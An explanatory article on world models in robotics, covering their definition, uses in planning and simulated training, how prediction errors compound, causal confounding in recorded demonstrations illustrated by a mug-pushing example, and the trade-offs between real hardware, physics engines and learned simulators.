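# World models in robotics: learning by simulated experiment

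## What a world model is and what a robot does with it

A world model predicts what a robot's sensors will record next if the robot takes a given action. A computer learns the model from recordings of past actions and their results, so nobody has to write the rules of motion by hand. Engineers use world models to choose a robot's actions, to train control software in simulation, and to test that software before it moves real hardware. The idea dates from the 1940s, and the first machine-learning versions from around 1990. Interest has grown quickly with recent progress in video generation, and *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li et al., 2026) now describes world models as a central component of the field.

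### The loop

Suppose, for example, that a robot arm on a workbench has to push a lidded mug with one fingertip to a mark 20 cm away, with a camera watching from above. Ten times a second, the control computer receives an observation, which consists of a camera image and the angles of the arm's joints, and sends back an action, such as "move the fingertip 1 cm forward". The mug slides, the camera records a new image, and the cycle starts again. Each step also gets a score, called the reward, which is 1 if the mug stands on the mark and 0 if it does not.

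The observation is incomplete because the lid hides whether the mug is full, and a single image does not show how fast the mug is sliding or how slippery the bench is. Engineers call the complete set of such facts the state. A decision problem in which the robot must act on partial observations of the state is called a partially observable Markov decision process. Zhu (2026) sets out the usual notation in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. The observation at step t is oₜ, the action is aₜ, and the history hₜ is the full record so far, o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ. The history gives the robot evidence about the hidden facts. For example, if the last push moved the mug less than usual, the mug is probably full.

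A policy is the rule or network that turns this history, together with the task, into the next action. Zhu writes it as π(aₜ | hₜ, g), where g is the task and the vertical bar means "given". A world model has the action on the other side of the bar:

p(next observation | history, action), or in symbols p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

The p stands for a probability distribution. The model predicts a distribution rather than a single image because the same push may slide the mug or tip it over, and the recordings may not be enough to determine which. Training adjusts the model's parameters until it assigns high probability to the observations that followed each recorded action.

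Camera images contain far more numbers than the task needs. Many world models therefore compress the history into a latent state, a compact internal summary, and predict the next summary instead of the next image. The model calculates the latent state from sensor data, so the latent state may leave out parts of the actual state, such as the weight of the mug, or get them wrong. Zhu considers a summary good enough if a robot acting on it alone could do as well as a robot acting on the whole history.

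One prediction covers a tenth of a second. To look further ahead, the program feeds the prediction back into the model as though the camera had recorded it, adds the next action, and predicts again. The resulting sequence is a rollout, and the number of steps a plan or training episode covers is its horizon. Pushing the mug to the mark at 1 cm per step needs a horizon of 20. A rollout can run open loop, with actions fixed in advance, or closed loop, with a policy picking each action based on the latest predicted observation.

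### Four things that people confuse

The company World Labs, which builds models that generate 3D scenes, calls "world model" one of the most overloaded terms in AI. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) sorts the systems by what they put out: renderers produce pixels for human eyes, simulators produce states, and planners produce actions. All of them count as world models in that scheme. For someone who has to build a robot's predictor, or judge whether it works, the scheme is too generous, since a network can do one of these jobs well and be useless for the others. Robotics needs these distinctions:

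| | What goes in | What comes out | Where its rules come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Observations so far and a proposed action | The next observation or latent state | Recordings of actions and their results |
| Policy | Observations so far and a task | An action | Demonstrations, or trial and error |
| Physics engine | A full description of the scene, with masses and friction, and the motor commands | The next state of the scene | Equations that people wrote |
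| Video generator without robot actions | Earlier frames, often with a text prompt | Later frames | Recorded video |

A policy gives the probability of an action, and a world model gives the probability of a result given that action. By the chain rule of probability, multiplying the two gives the probability of the action and result together. Some developers train one network, called a world action model, to produce both the action and the predicted result. An engineer can check a world model after every push by comparing its prediction with the next camera image. A policy that outputs "push forward" doesn't predict where the mug will go, so the engineer can only judge it by whether the task succeeds.

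A physics engine also predicts consequences, but someone has to measure the mug's mass and the bench's friction and enter them. A world model learns the effects of mass and friction from data, so nobody has to measure either, but it may learn those effects incorrectly.

A video generator is the easiest to mistake for a world model, because its output looks so similar. Given a clip of a hand near a mug, it may well show the hand lifting the mug by the handle, since that is what people in videos tend to do. Zhu notes that such a predictor averages over whatever behaviour its training data contain. It doesn't take an action as input, so it can't help a robot decide between pushing left and pushing right. Hou and colleagues likewise require a world model's predictions to change with the robot's action in a way that helps the robot act, so plausible future video alone does not qualify.

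They define actions more loosely, counting language instructions as well as motor commands. This seems risky, because a model that receives only the instruction "put the mug on the mark" can return a convincing video of success without showing which pushes would bring it about. One remedy is to add a second network, an inverse dynamics model, that works out which action would lead from one predicted frame to the next. But Zhu points out that some predicted changes may be impossible to produce with any available action. A quick way to expose the problem is to give a model the same history twice with different motor commands. If the real results would differ but the two predictions barely do, the model is of little use for control, however good the video looks.

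### Three uses

The most direct use of a world model is to choose actions while the robot runs. A planning program proposes several sequences of pushes, simulates each one with the model, and scores the results, for instance by how far the mug ends up from the mark. The robot then carries out only the first action of the best sequence. After the next camera image, the program plans again from scratch. Engineers call this model predictive control, and they used it with hand-written equations before they used it with learned models.

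Developers also use world models to train policies. The model replaces the real bench as a learned simulator. The policy picks a push, the model returns the predicted observation, and a learning algorithm reinforces the actions that earn reward. The policy can knock the simulated mug off the bench a thousand times without any real damage. The definition of a world model does not include a reward, so developers add a learned reward predictor or a separate network that judges success from the images. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey of video-based world models, also lists generating extra robot data to train policies that learn by imitation.

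The remaining use is testing. An engineer runs a finished policy in the world model and decides from the number of successes whether the policy is good enough to try on the real arm.

Some of these uses need a better model than others. During planning, the robot replaces the predicted observation with a real one after every action. But a policy trained or tested inside the model may get no real observations for the whole rollout, so the rollout's accuracy depends on whether small prediction errors grow.

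### How a small error grows

Pushing a mug from behind with one fingertip is unstable. Once the mug has drifted to one side of the line, each push tends to send it further out. Suppose the mug starts 1 cm off the line and each step multiplies the deviation by 1.10, but the world model has learned a nearly correct 1.12.

After one step, the true deviation is 1.10 cm and the predicted one is 1.12 cm, a difference that would be hard to see in a camera image. After ten steps, the gap is about half a centimetre. After 20 steps, two seconds into the push, the mug is 1.10²⁰ = 6.7 cm off the line, but the model predicts 1.12²⁰ = 9.6 cm. If the edge of the bench is 8 cm from the line, the model predicts that the mug has gone over the edge when it is still standing on the bench. A planner would then reject a safe push, and a test would wrongly record a fall.

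Twenty errors of 0.02 cm add up to only 0.4 cm, so most of the final gap of 2.9 cm comes from somewhere else. Writing out one step shows where:

next gap = 1.12 × current gap + 0.02 × true deviation

The first term is the old error, which grows by 12% at every step because the model bases each prediction on its previous one. The second is new error, which also grows, because the mug is drifting further out.

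Errors do not always grow like this. A mug in a shallow groove, for example, is drawn back towards the line. If the true factor is 0.90 and the learned factor is 0.92, the error after one step is again 0.02 cm, but it never reaches 0.09 cm, however long the rollout runs. A model's accuracy over one step is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy over twenty unless one also knows whether the task amplifies or damps deviations. Contact tasks often have some phases that amplify them and others that damp them.

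The example keeps the learned factor at 1.12 throughout, which makes the model look more accurate than a real one would be. A real model's factor would get worse as the rollout drifted out of distribution, into situations unlike anything in its training recordings. For example, its prediction for a mug 9 cm off the line would be a guess if no recording showed a mug there.

### Origins, and an early objection

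In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that thinking works by running a "small-scale model" of outside events. This lets a person design a bridge and know that it will bear a train without building a series of bridges to find out. Craik counted anything as a model if it worked in the same way as the process it imitated, in the respects that mattered at the time. A model need not look like the process, and Kelvin's tide predictor, for example, was a set of pulleys and levers. Craik expected every model to break down at some point because it is a different thing from the process.

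Around 1990 the computer scientist Richard Sutton turned the idea into a learning program called Dyna. His paper *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* already uses the term "world model". Dyna had to find its way through a maze on a 6-by-9 grid, with a reward only at the goal. After each real step it took k imaginary steps in a model learned from the real ones. With k = 0, it learned just one more step of the route on each trip to the goal. With k = 100, it had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. In the same year Jürgen Schmidhuber described a controller coupled to a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from step to step. The network predicted what the controller's actions would lead to.

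The term became popular again with Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018). Their system compressed each frame of a car-racing game into 32 numbers, and a second network, trained on 10,000 runs of random driving, learned to predict the next frame's 32 numbers. A controller with only 867 parameters then drove the car, using the compressed frame and the predictor's memory as input. It averaged 906 points, above the 900 needed to solve the game, but only 632 without the predictor's memory. Ha and Schmidhuber trained this controller in the game itself, but for a second game, in which the player dodges fireballs, they trained the controller entirely inside the model. It survived about 1,100 steps in the real game, against the 750 required, although some earlier controllers had learned to exploit the model's mistakes. Both environments were video games, where data from random play is easy to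 collect and gathering it damages no equipment.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that robots could do without such models. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) argues that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail, though a robot must sense it appropriately and often enough. Using this approach, the toy-car robots Tom and Jerry avoided obstacles and followed moving objects with only four one-bit infrared sensors and a program that fitted on a chip of 256 logic gates.

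Brooks was criticizing hand-built symbolic descriptions of the world, but his point that a model can fall out of date also applies to learned predictors. In Sutton's experiments, when a shortcut opened in a maze after 3,000 steps, two of the three versions of Dyna kept taking the longer route. Only the version that received a bonus for retrying actions it had not tried for a long time found the shortcut.

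Brooks's objection to world models is weaker when the robot needs an answer before it acts. Sensing shows that the mug has gone over the edge only after it happens. Model predictive control follows Brooks's advice to keep sensing the world, but it also uses a model. When the robot takes a new camera image at every step, the model's prediction for step 20 is off by 0.12 cm instead of 2.9 cm. The last steps of each new plan are still as uncertain as before, but the robot discards them and plans again.

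## What acting teaches that a fixed dataset does not

Replanning after every camera image corrects errors visible in the images, but it does not help if the model has learned the wrong effect for an action. This can happen even with accurate and plentiful recordings, because the effect the model learns can depend on who chose the recorded actions and what that person knew.

### An operator who knows more than the camera

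Suppose half the mugs on the bench are full. The lids hide which ones, but the operator who steers the arm for the recordings filled the mugs and remembers. The operator pushes empty mugs hard and full mugs gently. A hard push makes 80% of full mugs spill through the drinking hole, a gentle push makes 10% spill, and an empty mug has nothing to spill.

No recorded hard push ends in a spill, so a world model fitted to the recordings learns that P(spill | hard push), the share of recorded hard pushes followed by a spill, is 0%. To decide how to push, a robot instead needs P(spill | do(hard push)), the share of mugs that would spill if the robot pushed hard whatever was inside. The "do" notation, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, marks an action that someone sets from outside rather than one that an observer sees happen.

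Both quantities use the same 80%, but they weight the full mugs differently:

P(spill | hard push) = 0.8 × P(full | hard push) = 0.8 × 0 = 0%

P(spill | do(hard push)) = 0.8 × P(full) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

When the operator pushes hard, that is evidence that the mug is empty. When the robot decides to push hard, its decision is no evidence about the contents at all. The same calculation for gentle pushes completes the picture:

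| | Spills in the recordings | Spills if the robot pushes every mug this way |
|---|---|---|
| Hard push | 0% | 40% |
| Gentle push | 10% | 5% |

The recordings wrongly make hard pushes look safer than gentle ones. A planner that relies on the recordings will push every mug hard and spill 40%, whereas pushing them all gently would spill 5%. Copying the operator doesn't work either. The camera images before hard and gentle pushes look the same, so a policy that reproduces the operator's mix will push half of all mugs hard, regardless of contents. It will spill 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 22.5% of all mugs, compared with the operator's 5%.

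A million more recordings by the same operator would still show 0% spills after hard pushes. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027) proves a general version of this. The paper is about language-model agents that operate software tools, but its theorem requires only a hidden factor that influences both the action and the outcome. Even the best possible predictor of the recordings then has an extra squared error under intervention, at least as large as the squared gap between its prediction and the true average effect. For the hard push, this gap squared is (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16. A model that predicted the correct 40% would still have an average squared error of 0.24, because it couldn't tell which mugs would spill, while the model fitted to the recordings has an error of 0.40.

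### When recordings are enough

*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions under which a world model can learn the effects of a robot's actions from fixed recordings. First, once the model accounts for the recorded history, no hidden factor may influence both the choice of action and the outcome. Second, the recordings must include enough different actions in each kind of situation.

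The mug recordings have both problems, since they also contain no hard push on a full mug. Adding variety alone would not fix them. Suppose the operator slips and pushes 10% of the full mugs hard. Out of 1,000 mugs, 500 empty and 50 full ones now get a hard push, and 40 of the full ones spill. The recorded spill rate for hard pushes is then 40 out of 550, or 7%, far below the 40% that would spill if every mug were pushed hard.

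But if someone writes down which mugs were full, the same 550 pushes are enough. Without that information, even a million more recordings would not be. Of the 50 full mugs, 40 spilled, and none of the empty ones did. Half the mugs on the bench are full, so the model can average the two spill rates, 80% and 0%, to get 40%.

Alternatively, a coin toss can decide how hard to push. The toss doesn't depend on the mug's contents, so full mugs are as likely to be pushed hard as any others, and the raw spill rate comes out at 40% without anyone recording what was inside. Researchers call such records interventional data. Ha and Schmidhuber's recordings of random driving were interventional, although their predictor learned from them as a fixed dataset.

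The history can also make up for the missing column. If the operator doesn't know the contents but first nudges each mug and bases the decision on how far it slides, the log already contains everything that influenced the decision. Yu and colleagues say that logs are this complete in fully instrumented simulators and many tabletop set-ups. A program that chooses pushes from the logged images meets the condition automatically, but a person at the bench may not, because they can hear liquid slosh. Anyone judging a dataset should therefore ask what the person or program choosing the actions knew that the log leaves out.

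Video of people is abundant but harder to learn from. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the actions and physical states behind it often remain unobserved. Developers then have to infer the actions with another network, in some systems as latent actions, which are codes the network learns on its own. Yu and colleagues point out that this inference introduces errors, and that the video does not record what the person knew. They conclude that, in general, such data are not enough to determine the effect of an action, even if the robot's environment can be reset exactly.

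### How imitation drifts

Learning by imitation has a further weakness, even when nothing is hidden. Suppose the operator is skilled and never lets the mug stray more than 1 cm from the line. A policy trained on these demonstrations then makes one slightly wrong push that leaves the mug 2 cm off. No demonstration shows what to do there, so the next push is more likely to be wrong too.

The roboticists Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give their result as:

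J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here π* is the expert, π is the policy imitating it, and J is the expected total cost over T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert, measured in situations the expert encounters.

The square comes from counting steps. At each of the T steps, the policy has a chance of about ε of making its first mistake. After that, it may be in unfamiliar situations for the rest of the task and incur the maximum penalty at every remaining step. There are at most T of these steps, so the total is at most about T × ε × T, or T²ε.

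For a push of 20 steps with an error rate of 1%, the extra cost could be as high as 4, out of a possible 20. If each mistake affected only one step, the extra cost would be 0.2. For a task of 200 steps, the bound is 400, which exceeds the maximum possible cost of 200, so it guarantees nothing. Ross and colleagues note that some problems do reach this quadratic rate, but it is a worst case, and the extra cost for a mug in a groove would be far lower.

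A remedy called DAgger lets the learned policy act. The expert then labels each situation the policy reached with the action the expert would have taken, and the policy trains again on all the data so far. The extra cost now grows roughly as uTε, where ε is the error in situations that the learned policies reach and u is the most that a single mistake can add to that cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to T. If one bad push sends the mug off the bench, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

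DAgger improves a policy using the same kind of expert answers as a fixed dataset of demonstrations, but it collects them in the situations that the policy's own actions lead to. A world model fitted only to careful demonstrations lacks data from such situations, including what follows a bad push, when a robot most needs the prediction.

### Running the same moment twice

In a physics engine, a robot can push the same mug twice from exactly the same state, which is impossible on a real bench. *Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026) used this to train world models directly on the effects of actions. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, predicts latent states. Resani and Shi saved the simulator's complete state, including its random numbers, and ran it forward once with an action and once with a reference action, usually doing nothing. Everything else was identical, so any difference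 between the two futures was the effect of the action.

Ordinary training penalizes the error in each predicted future, and Do-JEPA also penalizes the error in the difference between predicted futures. The effect of one push is often small compared with the whole scene, so two predictions can both be nearly right while the difference between them is mostly wrong.

The main experiments used a well-chosen control group, which trained on both futures from every pair as ordinary examples, without comparing them. Because it had the same interventional data, the results measure how much the comparison adds, but not whether intervention itself helps.

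In Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a block, Resani and Shi trained an existing model further on 10,000 pairs. The error in the predicted effect was 28.4% lower than the control's when measured in latent states. The results were mixed when the error was measured in the block's actual movement. On a fresh test set with actions drawn at random from the expert's repertoire, the error was 3% higher than the control's for pairs in which the block moved. After training on natural sequences of expert actions, the error was 13.5% lower than the control's on test sequences of the same kind. The benefit seems to depend a good deal on which actions the training pairs contain.

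In a second environment, where a robot finger pushes a block, the effect error was about 20% lower than the control's when the testers changed the block's mass and friction. But models trained this way from scratch were 51–53% worse at ordinary prediction. Adding the comparison only at the end of training removed almost all of this deficit, but reduced the improvement in effect error to about 13%.

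A smaller synthetic test is the closest to the mug problem. It had four objects arranged in a ring and three irrelevant variables, which moved with the action during training (a correlation of 0.95) and opposite to it in the test. One model, which had to assign each action to a single variable, assigned it to an irrelevant one in every test case. With a training signal from the immediate difference within each pair, it identified the right object 99.95% of the time. Low prediction error did not show that a model could locate the action, since the model with the lowest error had no mechanism for doing so.

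None of this has made a robot more successful yet. When Resani and Shi added paired training to an existing planner, its success rate over 600 simulated episodes stayed within 3 percentage points of the original. They acknowledge that the method needs a simulator that can restore its state exactly. Two real trials never share the same state and noise, so the difference between them is noisy and may be biased.

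### What video and orbits have taught models

Recordings might fall short because of hidden causes, but a network might also fail to learn the underlying rules even from clean recordings. In the best-known test of this for video, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues built a two-dimensional simulator of moving and colliding objects. It gave them unlimited video that obeyed the laws of mechanics exactly, and they trained video generators on it to predict the motion from the opening frames.

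The video models were essentially perfect on cases like those in training and improved with scale on new combinations of familiar elements, but they failed outside the range of the training data. They appeared to copy the most similar training example, matching by colour first, then size, velocity and shape. Kang and colleagues concluded that scaling alone was not enough for video models to discover physical laws.

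Two years later, this conclusion looks too broad. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted six large video generators to predict how a hanging lamp swings when an earthquake shakes the ceiling. It trained them on 5,206 simulated videos, with the ceiling's motion as an extra input and no physics in the training objective. Before this training, none of the six could produce a normal swing.

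Afterwards all six models reproduced the lamp's resonance, and five also reproduced a subtler law, that a pendulum swings more slowly at large angles. A real pendulum's period is 7.1% longer at 60° than at 10°. The terms that produce this effect made up only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement in the training videos, so a model could not have reproduced it by copying the bulk of the motion. Li and colleagues also halved, switched or stopped the shaking halfway through, in 63 variations unlike any training record. The best model, Wan, followed 60 of them accurately, and the weakest followed 27.

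Given a single image of a lamp released at 60°, only Wan made it swing correctly, and only in three of four random seeds. Five models did so when given two seconds of earlier motion, so the four besides Wan had learned the law of motion but could not infer the lamp's state from one image.

These models could learn the effects of an action-like input from a fixed dataset because the shaking came from earthquake records, nothing about the lamp influenced it, and the models received it as an input. The earthquake played the same role as the coin toss. General-purpose generators that only receive a picture or a prompt are less reliable. In examples from *Principia* (2026), a set of physics tests for video models, one generator made two blocks of different mass travel similar distances after springs pushed them, but another correctly showed a solid cylinder rolling ahead of a hollow one.

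A model can also predict accurately without having learned a general law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting suns. It predicted positions in unseen solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet, and used a formula-searching program to find the law its answers followed.

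The program found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were nonsense. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

Part of this failure may lie in the data. The simulated planets did not pull on each other, and a light planet's orbit barely depends on its mass. The positions therefore contain almost no information about a planet's mass, although the force on it is proportional to that mass. Pushing a planet would reveal its mass, as with the full mug. The data can't be the whole explanation, though, because three of the five formulas also leave out the distance to the sun, which the positions show directly.

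Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. Models trained on records of games nearly always proposed legal moves. But when one model had to reconstruct the board, it often made errors that left the legal moves unchanged. It had learned little beyond what its training task required. A robot's world model could likewise fail to learn the weight of a mug if weight rarely affected what happened in the recordings.

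### Learning to experiment by watching

A stronger reply to the sceptics is that recorded data can include the results of experiments. Pearl has argued, in *The Book of Why* and elsewhere, that systems which only fit observed data cannot reason about actions. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) respond in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that data received passively need not be observational. Someone who reads a scientific paper, for example, learns passively from experimental data.

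One experiment used a system of five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed in every episode. An expert program first set each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. A network learned only by imitating recordings of this expert. D never affected E during training, but in the test episodes it was the strongest influence on E. The network had to discover this by acting for itself, and then use it.

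The agent came close to the best possible reward, and its choices matched the expert strategy better than they matched any rule based on correlations. In a version with ten variables, it also learned to experiment only on the ones marked as relevant, including sets of variables it had never seen an expert test. A language model with 70 billion parameters could do a simpler text version after four worked examples, provided they included explanations.

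The network learned from the recordings how to find causes, but it still had to run the experiments itself. Lampinen and colleagues show that observing during the test was not enough. They also say that active learning will generally do better than passive learning, and that their causal systems were small and had no feedback loops. For a robot at the bench, the equivalent would be recordings of someone who nudges every mug before deciding how hard to push. A policy could learn to nudge from those recordings, then use nudges to learn about mugs that nobody had recorded.

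The practical case for recorded data rests on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. These models learn mainly from demonstrations. OpenVLA, released in 2024, learned from about 970,000 demonstrations. Across 29 tasks, its success rate was 16.5 percentage points higher than that of a model with seven times as many parameters. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed its π0.5 model cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data.

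These results don't contradict the T²ε bound, which describes the worst case. Large collections of demonstrations contain slips and recoveries, and small errors do little harm in many household tasks. An imitator also has less to learn than a planner, because it doesn't have to predict the results of actions that experts avoid. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the limitation of such policies, because a direct mapping from observation to action has no explicit means of comparing alternatives or anticipating delayed consequences. These policies may have some of that ability implicitly, since a theorem shows that sufficiently general agents must contain a world model. Even so, many developers now treat demonstrations as a starting point. Yu and colleagues list several systems that improve a vision-language-action model by trial and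 error inside a learned simulator.

### The dispute over static corpora

A static corpus is a collection of text, video or demonstrations that the learner cannot add to by acting. Prominent researchers disagree about how much a machine can learn from one.

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun argues that people and animals learn most of their background knowledge by watching, with very little interaction, and that machines should do the same by predicting abstract summaries of what comes next instead of every pixel. In this view, text provides too little information, but passive video is central, so LeCun does not reject all static data, though he is often cited as an opponent of it. V-JEPA 2 follows this plan, learning first from a large body of video and then from a small amount of robot data.

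*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver and Dyna's creator, Richard Sutton, argues that human data are yielding less and less progress and cannot take a system beyond what people already know. They expect agents to learn mainly from long streams of their own actions and the results, with world models as one way of using that experience.

Others expect more recorded data to be enough, or nearly enough. When OpenAI introduced its video generator Sora in 2024, it described scaling up such models as a promising route to general simulators of the physical world. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) rejects a similar view about language models, that world-model-like behaviour will emerge with sufficient scale. Its evidence comes from a game whose rules exist only as text. Language models playing from the text won about 11% of games, while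 agents that had practised in a simulator of the game won about 79%.

The agents had practice, the exact rules and the full state of the game, so this comparison doesn't show which of these made the difference. Alaswad and colleagues also built the simulator from the written rules, so its dynamics came from static text. They concede that a world model trained only on passive observations can learn spurious correlations too.

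The mug example suggests that each side is partly right. More recordings from the same operator would change nothing, which supports Silver and Sutton. Recordings from thousands of operators would help, because many would not know what was in the mugs and would sometimes push full ones hard. This is probably the best argument for scale. But the estimate would depend on how many operators did not know, a number nobody would have. A few dozen pushes chosen by coin toss would be enough to measure the effect of pushing hard, though some would spill coffee.

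### Where experiment enters

Most robot world models are fitted to fixed recordings, so learning from experiment does not set them apart from other systems. A world model trained on the operator's data incorrectly predicts the results of hard pushes, even though it takes actions as input. Experimentation can happen at three points: when people or robots gather the data, when a planner queries the model with new actions, and when the developers retrain the model on what happened.

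A query can be very useful, because the model can combine short recorded effects into long sequences that nobody has tried, such as 20 pushes in a new order. But a query is an experiment on the model only, so it adds no information about the real bench. If the model has wrongly learned that hard pushes never spill, a thousand simulated hard pushes will not reveal the error.

The prediction gets corrected when the robot acts on it and the results are added to the training data. Yu and colleagues' survey includes systems that improve the policy and the world model together this way, such as VLAW and World-VLA-Loop. Even then, the old recordings can keep distorting the model. Suppose the operator's data contain 500 hard pushes, all on empty mugs, and the robot now pushes 500 more mugs hard and spills 200. A model fitted to all 1,000 pushes would estimate the spill rate at 20%, although the new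 data alone give the correct rate of 40%.

The robot might never make all 500 pushes. If it retrains after every push and always picks the type with the lower estimated spill rate, its pooled estimate for hard pushes passes the 10% recorded for gentle ones after about 167 pushes and 67 spills. The robot then correctly switches to gentle pushes, but it stops learning about hard ones. Its estimate for hard pushes stays near 10%, when the true rate is 40%, and this could mislead it in a later task that requires a hard push. If the log also shows whether the operator or the robot chose each push, the developers can estimate the effect of a hard push from the robot's own trials alone and get 40%.

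## Choosing where the robot experiments: real hardware, a physics engine or a learned simulator

To find out how often a hard push spills coffee, a robot has to push some full mugs hard. It can push real mugs of coffee on a bench, or simulated ones in a physics engine or a learned simulator. A learned simulator fitted to the operator's recordings would predict no spills.

Experiments on real hardware give accurate results, but they are slow. *Physical AI* (2026) lists slow interactions, burdensome resets, wear, delayed rewards and safety risks, and concludes that large-scale random exploration on physical robots is generally impractical. Resets alone can take up most of the time. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports training a robot to plug in an Ethernet cable in two hours, of which only 15 minutes was robot data. At that ratio, a two-second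 push takes 16 seconds of hardware time. Five hundred hard pushes, half of them on full mugs, would take 2.2 hours and leave 200 spills to clean up, whereas a physics engine can run all 500 at once.

| | Real hardware | Physics engine | Learned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per trial | Robot time, wear and a person to reset the scene | A little computing | A little computing for a small model, much more for a large video model |
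| Speed | Real time plus resets | Thousands of copies at once | Many copies at once, though a large video model can be slower than the robot |
| Risk of damage | Present in every trial | None until the policy moves to the robot | None until the policy moves to the robot |
| Fidelity of contact | Exact | Good for a few rigid objects, poorer for soft or wet ones | Limited by the contacts in the recordings |
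| Effort for a new task | Arrange the scene and a way to judge success | Model each object, estimate its properties and write a reward | Record robot data with similar contacts and train a judge of success |

The right choice depends on how many trials the job needs. A few dozen pushes are enough to estimate a spill rate, so real hardware is the obvious place to measure it. A policy that starts with no skill may need millions of pushes, which is too many to run on real hardware.

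### Thousands of mugs at once

Training in a physics engine usually goes like this:

1. An engineer describes the arm, the bench and the mug to the engine and writes a reward. For properties that nobody knows exactly, the engineer sets a range, such as 0.3 to 0.7 kg for the mug's mass, 0.2 to 0.4 for its friction coefficient and 20 to 120 milliseconds for the delay between a command and the arm's movement.
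2. The program creates, say, 4,096 copies of the scene on a graphics processor and picks a random mass, friction and delay for each.
3. A single policy controls all the copies. It receives 4,096 observations and returns 4,096 pushes, and the engine moves every scene forward by a tenth of a second.
4. After 20 steps, a learning algorithm makes the pushes that earned more reward than expected more likely.
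5. The program resets the scenes with new random values and starts again.

Each round contains 81,920 steps, or 2.3 hours of pushing. A thousand rounds add up to 95 days.

Domain randomisation varies physical properties of the simulator, such as friction, during training. The policy never receives the friction coefficient as an input, so it has to find pushes that work across the whole range. A flick that slides a mug 20 cm when the coefficient is 0.3 slides it 30 cm when it is 0.2 and 15 cm when it is 0.4. A slow push that keeps the fingertip on the mug leaves it at the target in all three cases, so training favours that push. A policy with memory can also nudge the mug first and use the result to choose its push.

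The method depends on the real conditions falling within the simulated ranges. If the bench is wet and the true coefficient is 0.1, or if coffee sloshes in a mug that the equations treat as solid, none of the 4,096 copies resembles the real bench. Very wide ranges tend to make the policy slow and cautious with the real mug, because it has to cope with so many different ones.

### Why walking came before cloth

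In 2021, researchers at ETH Zurich and the chipmaker NVIDIA took about 20 minutes to train a four-legged robot to walk over uneven ground, using thousands of simulated copies on one graphics processor. The policy then worked on the real robot. Progress with cloth, cables and granular materials such as rice has been slower.

One difficulty in simulating cloth or grains is the number of variables and contacts to track. For a robot with 12 joints, six numbers give the position and orientation of the body, and 12 more give the joint angles. A cloth modelled as a grid of 50 by 50 points has 7,500 coordinates, and any part of it can touch any other. A bowl of rice contains thousands of grains, each in contact with several neighbours.

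The unknowns are also harder to bound for cloth than for a walking robot. For the robot, they are mostly masses, friction, motor strength and delay, and an engineer can put a sensible range on each. Cloth resists stretching, bending and shearing by different amounts in different directions, and it rubs against itself. If the equations for this behaviour have the wrong form, randomising their constants won't bring the simulation any closer to the real cloth.

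Walking also tolerates errors. A foot that lands 1 cm off target rarely matters because the next step can correct it, whereas a cable plug that is 1 mm off doesn't go in. A robot can walk using only its joint and balance sensors, but it needs a camera to fold a shirt. The simulator then has to produce images that resemble real ones, and the camera can't see the underside of a fold.

Companies that sell the tools say the gap is narrowing. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) presents NVIDIA's Isaac Lab 3.0, an open-source framework for training robots in simulation. NVIDIA says that closer integration with the physics engine Newton lets the framework model cables, cloth and many-jointed robot hands. In one camera-based hand-manipulation benchmark, the company measured up to 2.5 times the training throughput of Isaac Lab 2.3, which ran on the PhysX engine. Throughput measures how fast the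 simulated practice runs, not whether simulated cloth folds like real cloth.

### Turning a real scene into a simulation

Building a simulation by hand for every new task is expensive, and companies are trying to automate it. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (July 2026) describes a process the company calls real-to-sim-to-real. Its engineers capture the robot, its sensors, the surroundings, the objects and some demonstrations of the task, and reconstruct them as an interactive simulation. They check the result by sending the same fixed list of actions to the simulation and the real robot. The company says that in a box-packing example, the observations, the objects' movements and the outcomes matched closely.

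The program then generates thousands of variations with different objects, clutter, lighting, physics and camera positions. This is domain randomisation again, but because it starts from a measured scene, the ranges of variation can be narrower. The system combines scenes generated by world models with a robotic simulation, so it falls between a physics engine and a learned simulator.

World Labs claims that policies trained this way learned complex manipulation "with zero real-world training data" and then ran for hours on physical robots. But the reconstruction itself uses recordings of the real task. Transfer from simulation alone is also not new, since OpenAI trained a robot hand in a physics engine to turn a block in 2018. Doing it cheaply for each new task would be new. The open-loop check shows only that the simulation is right for the actions on the list. A policy in training will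 try others, and a reconstruction that matches ten gentle pushes may still be wrong about hard ones.

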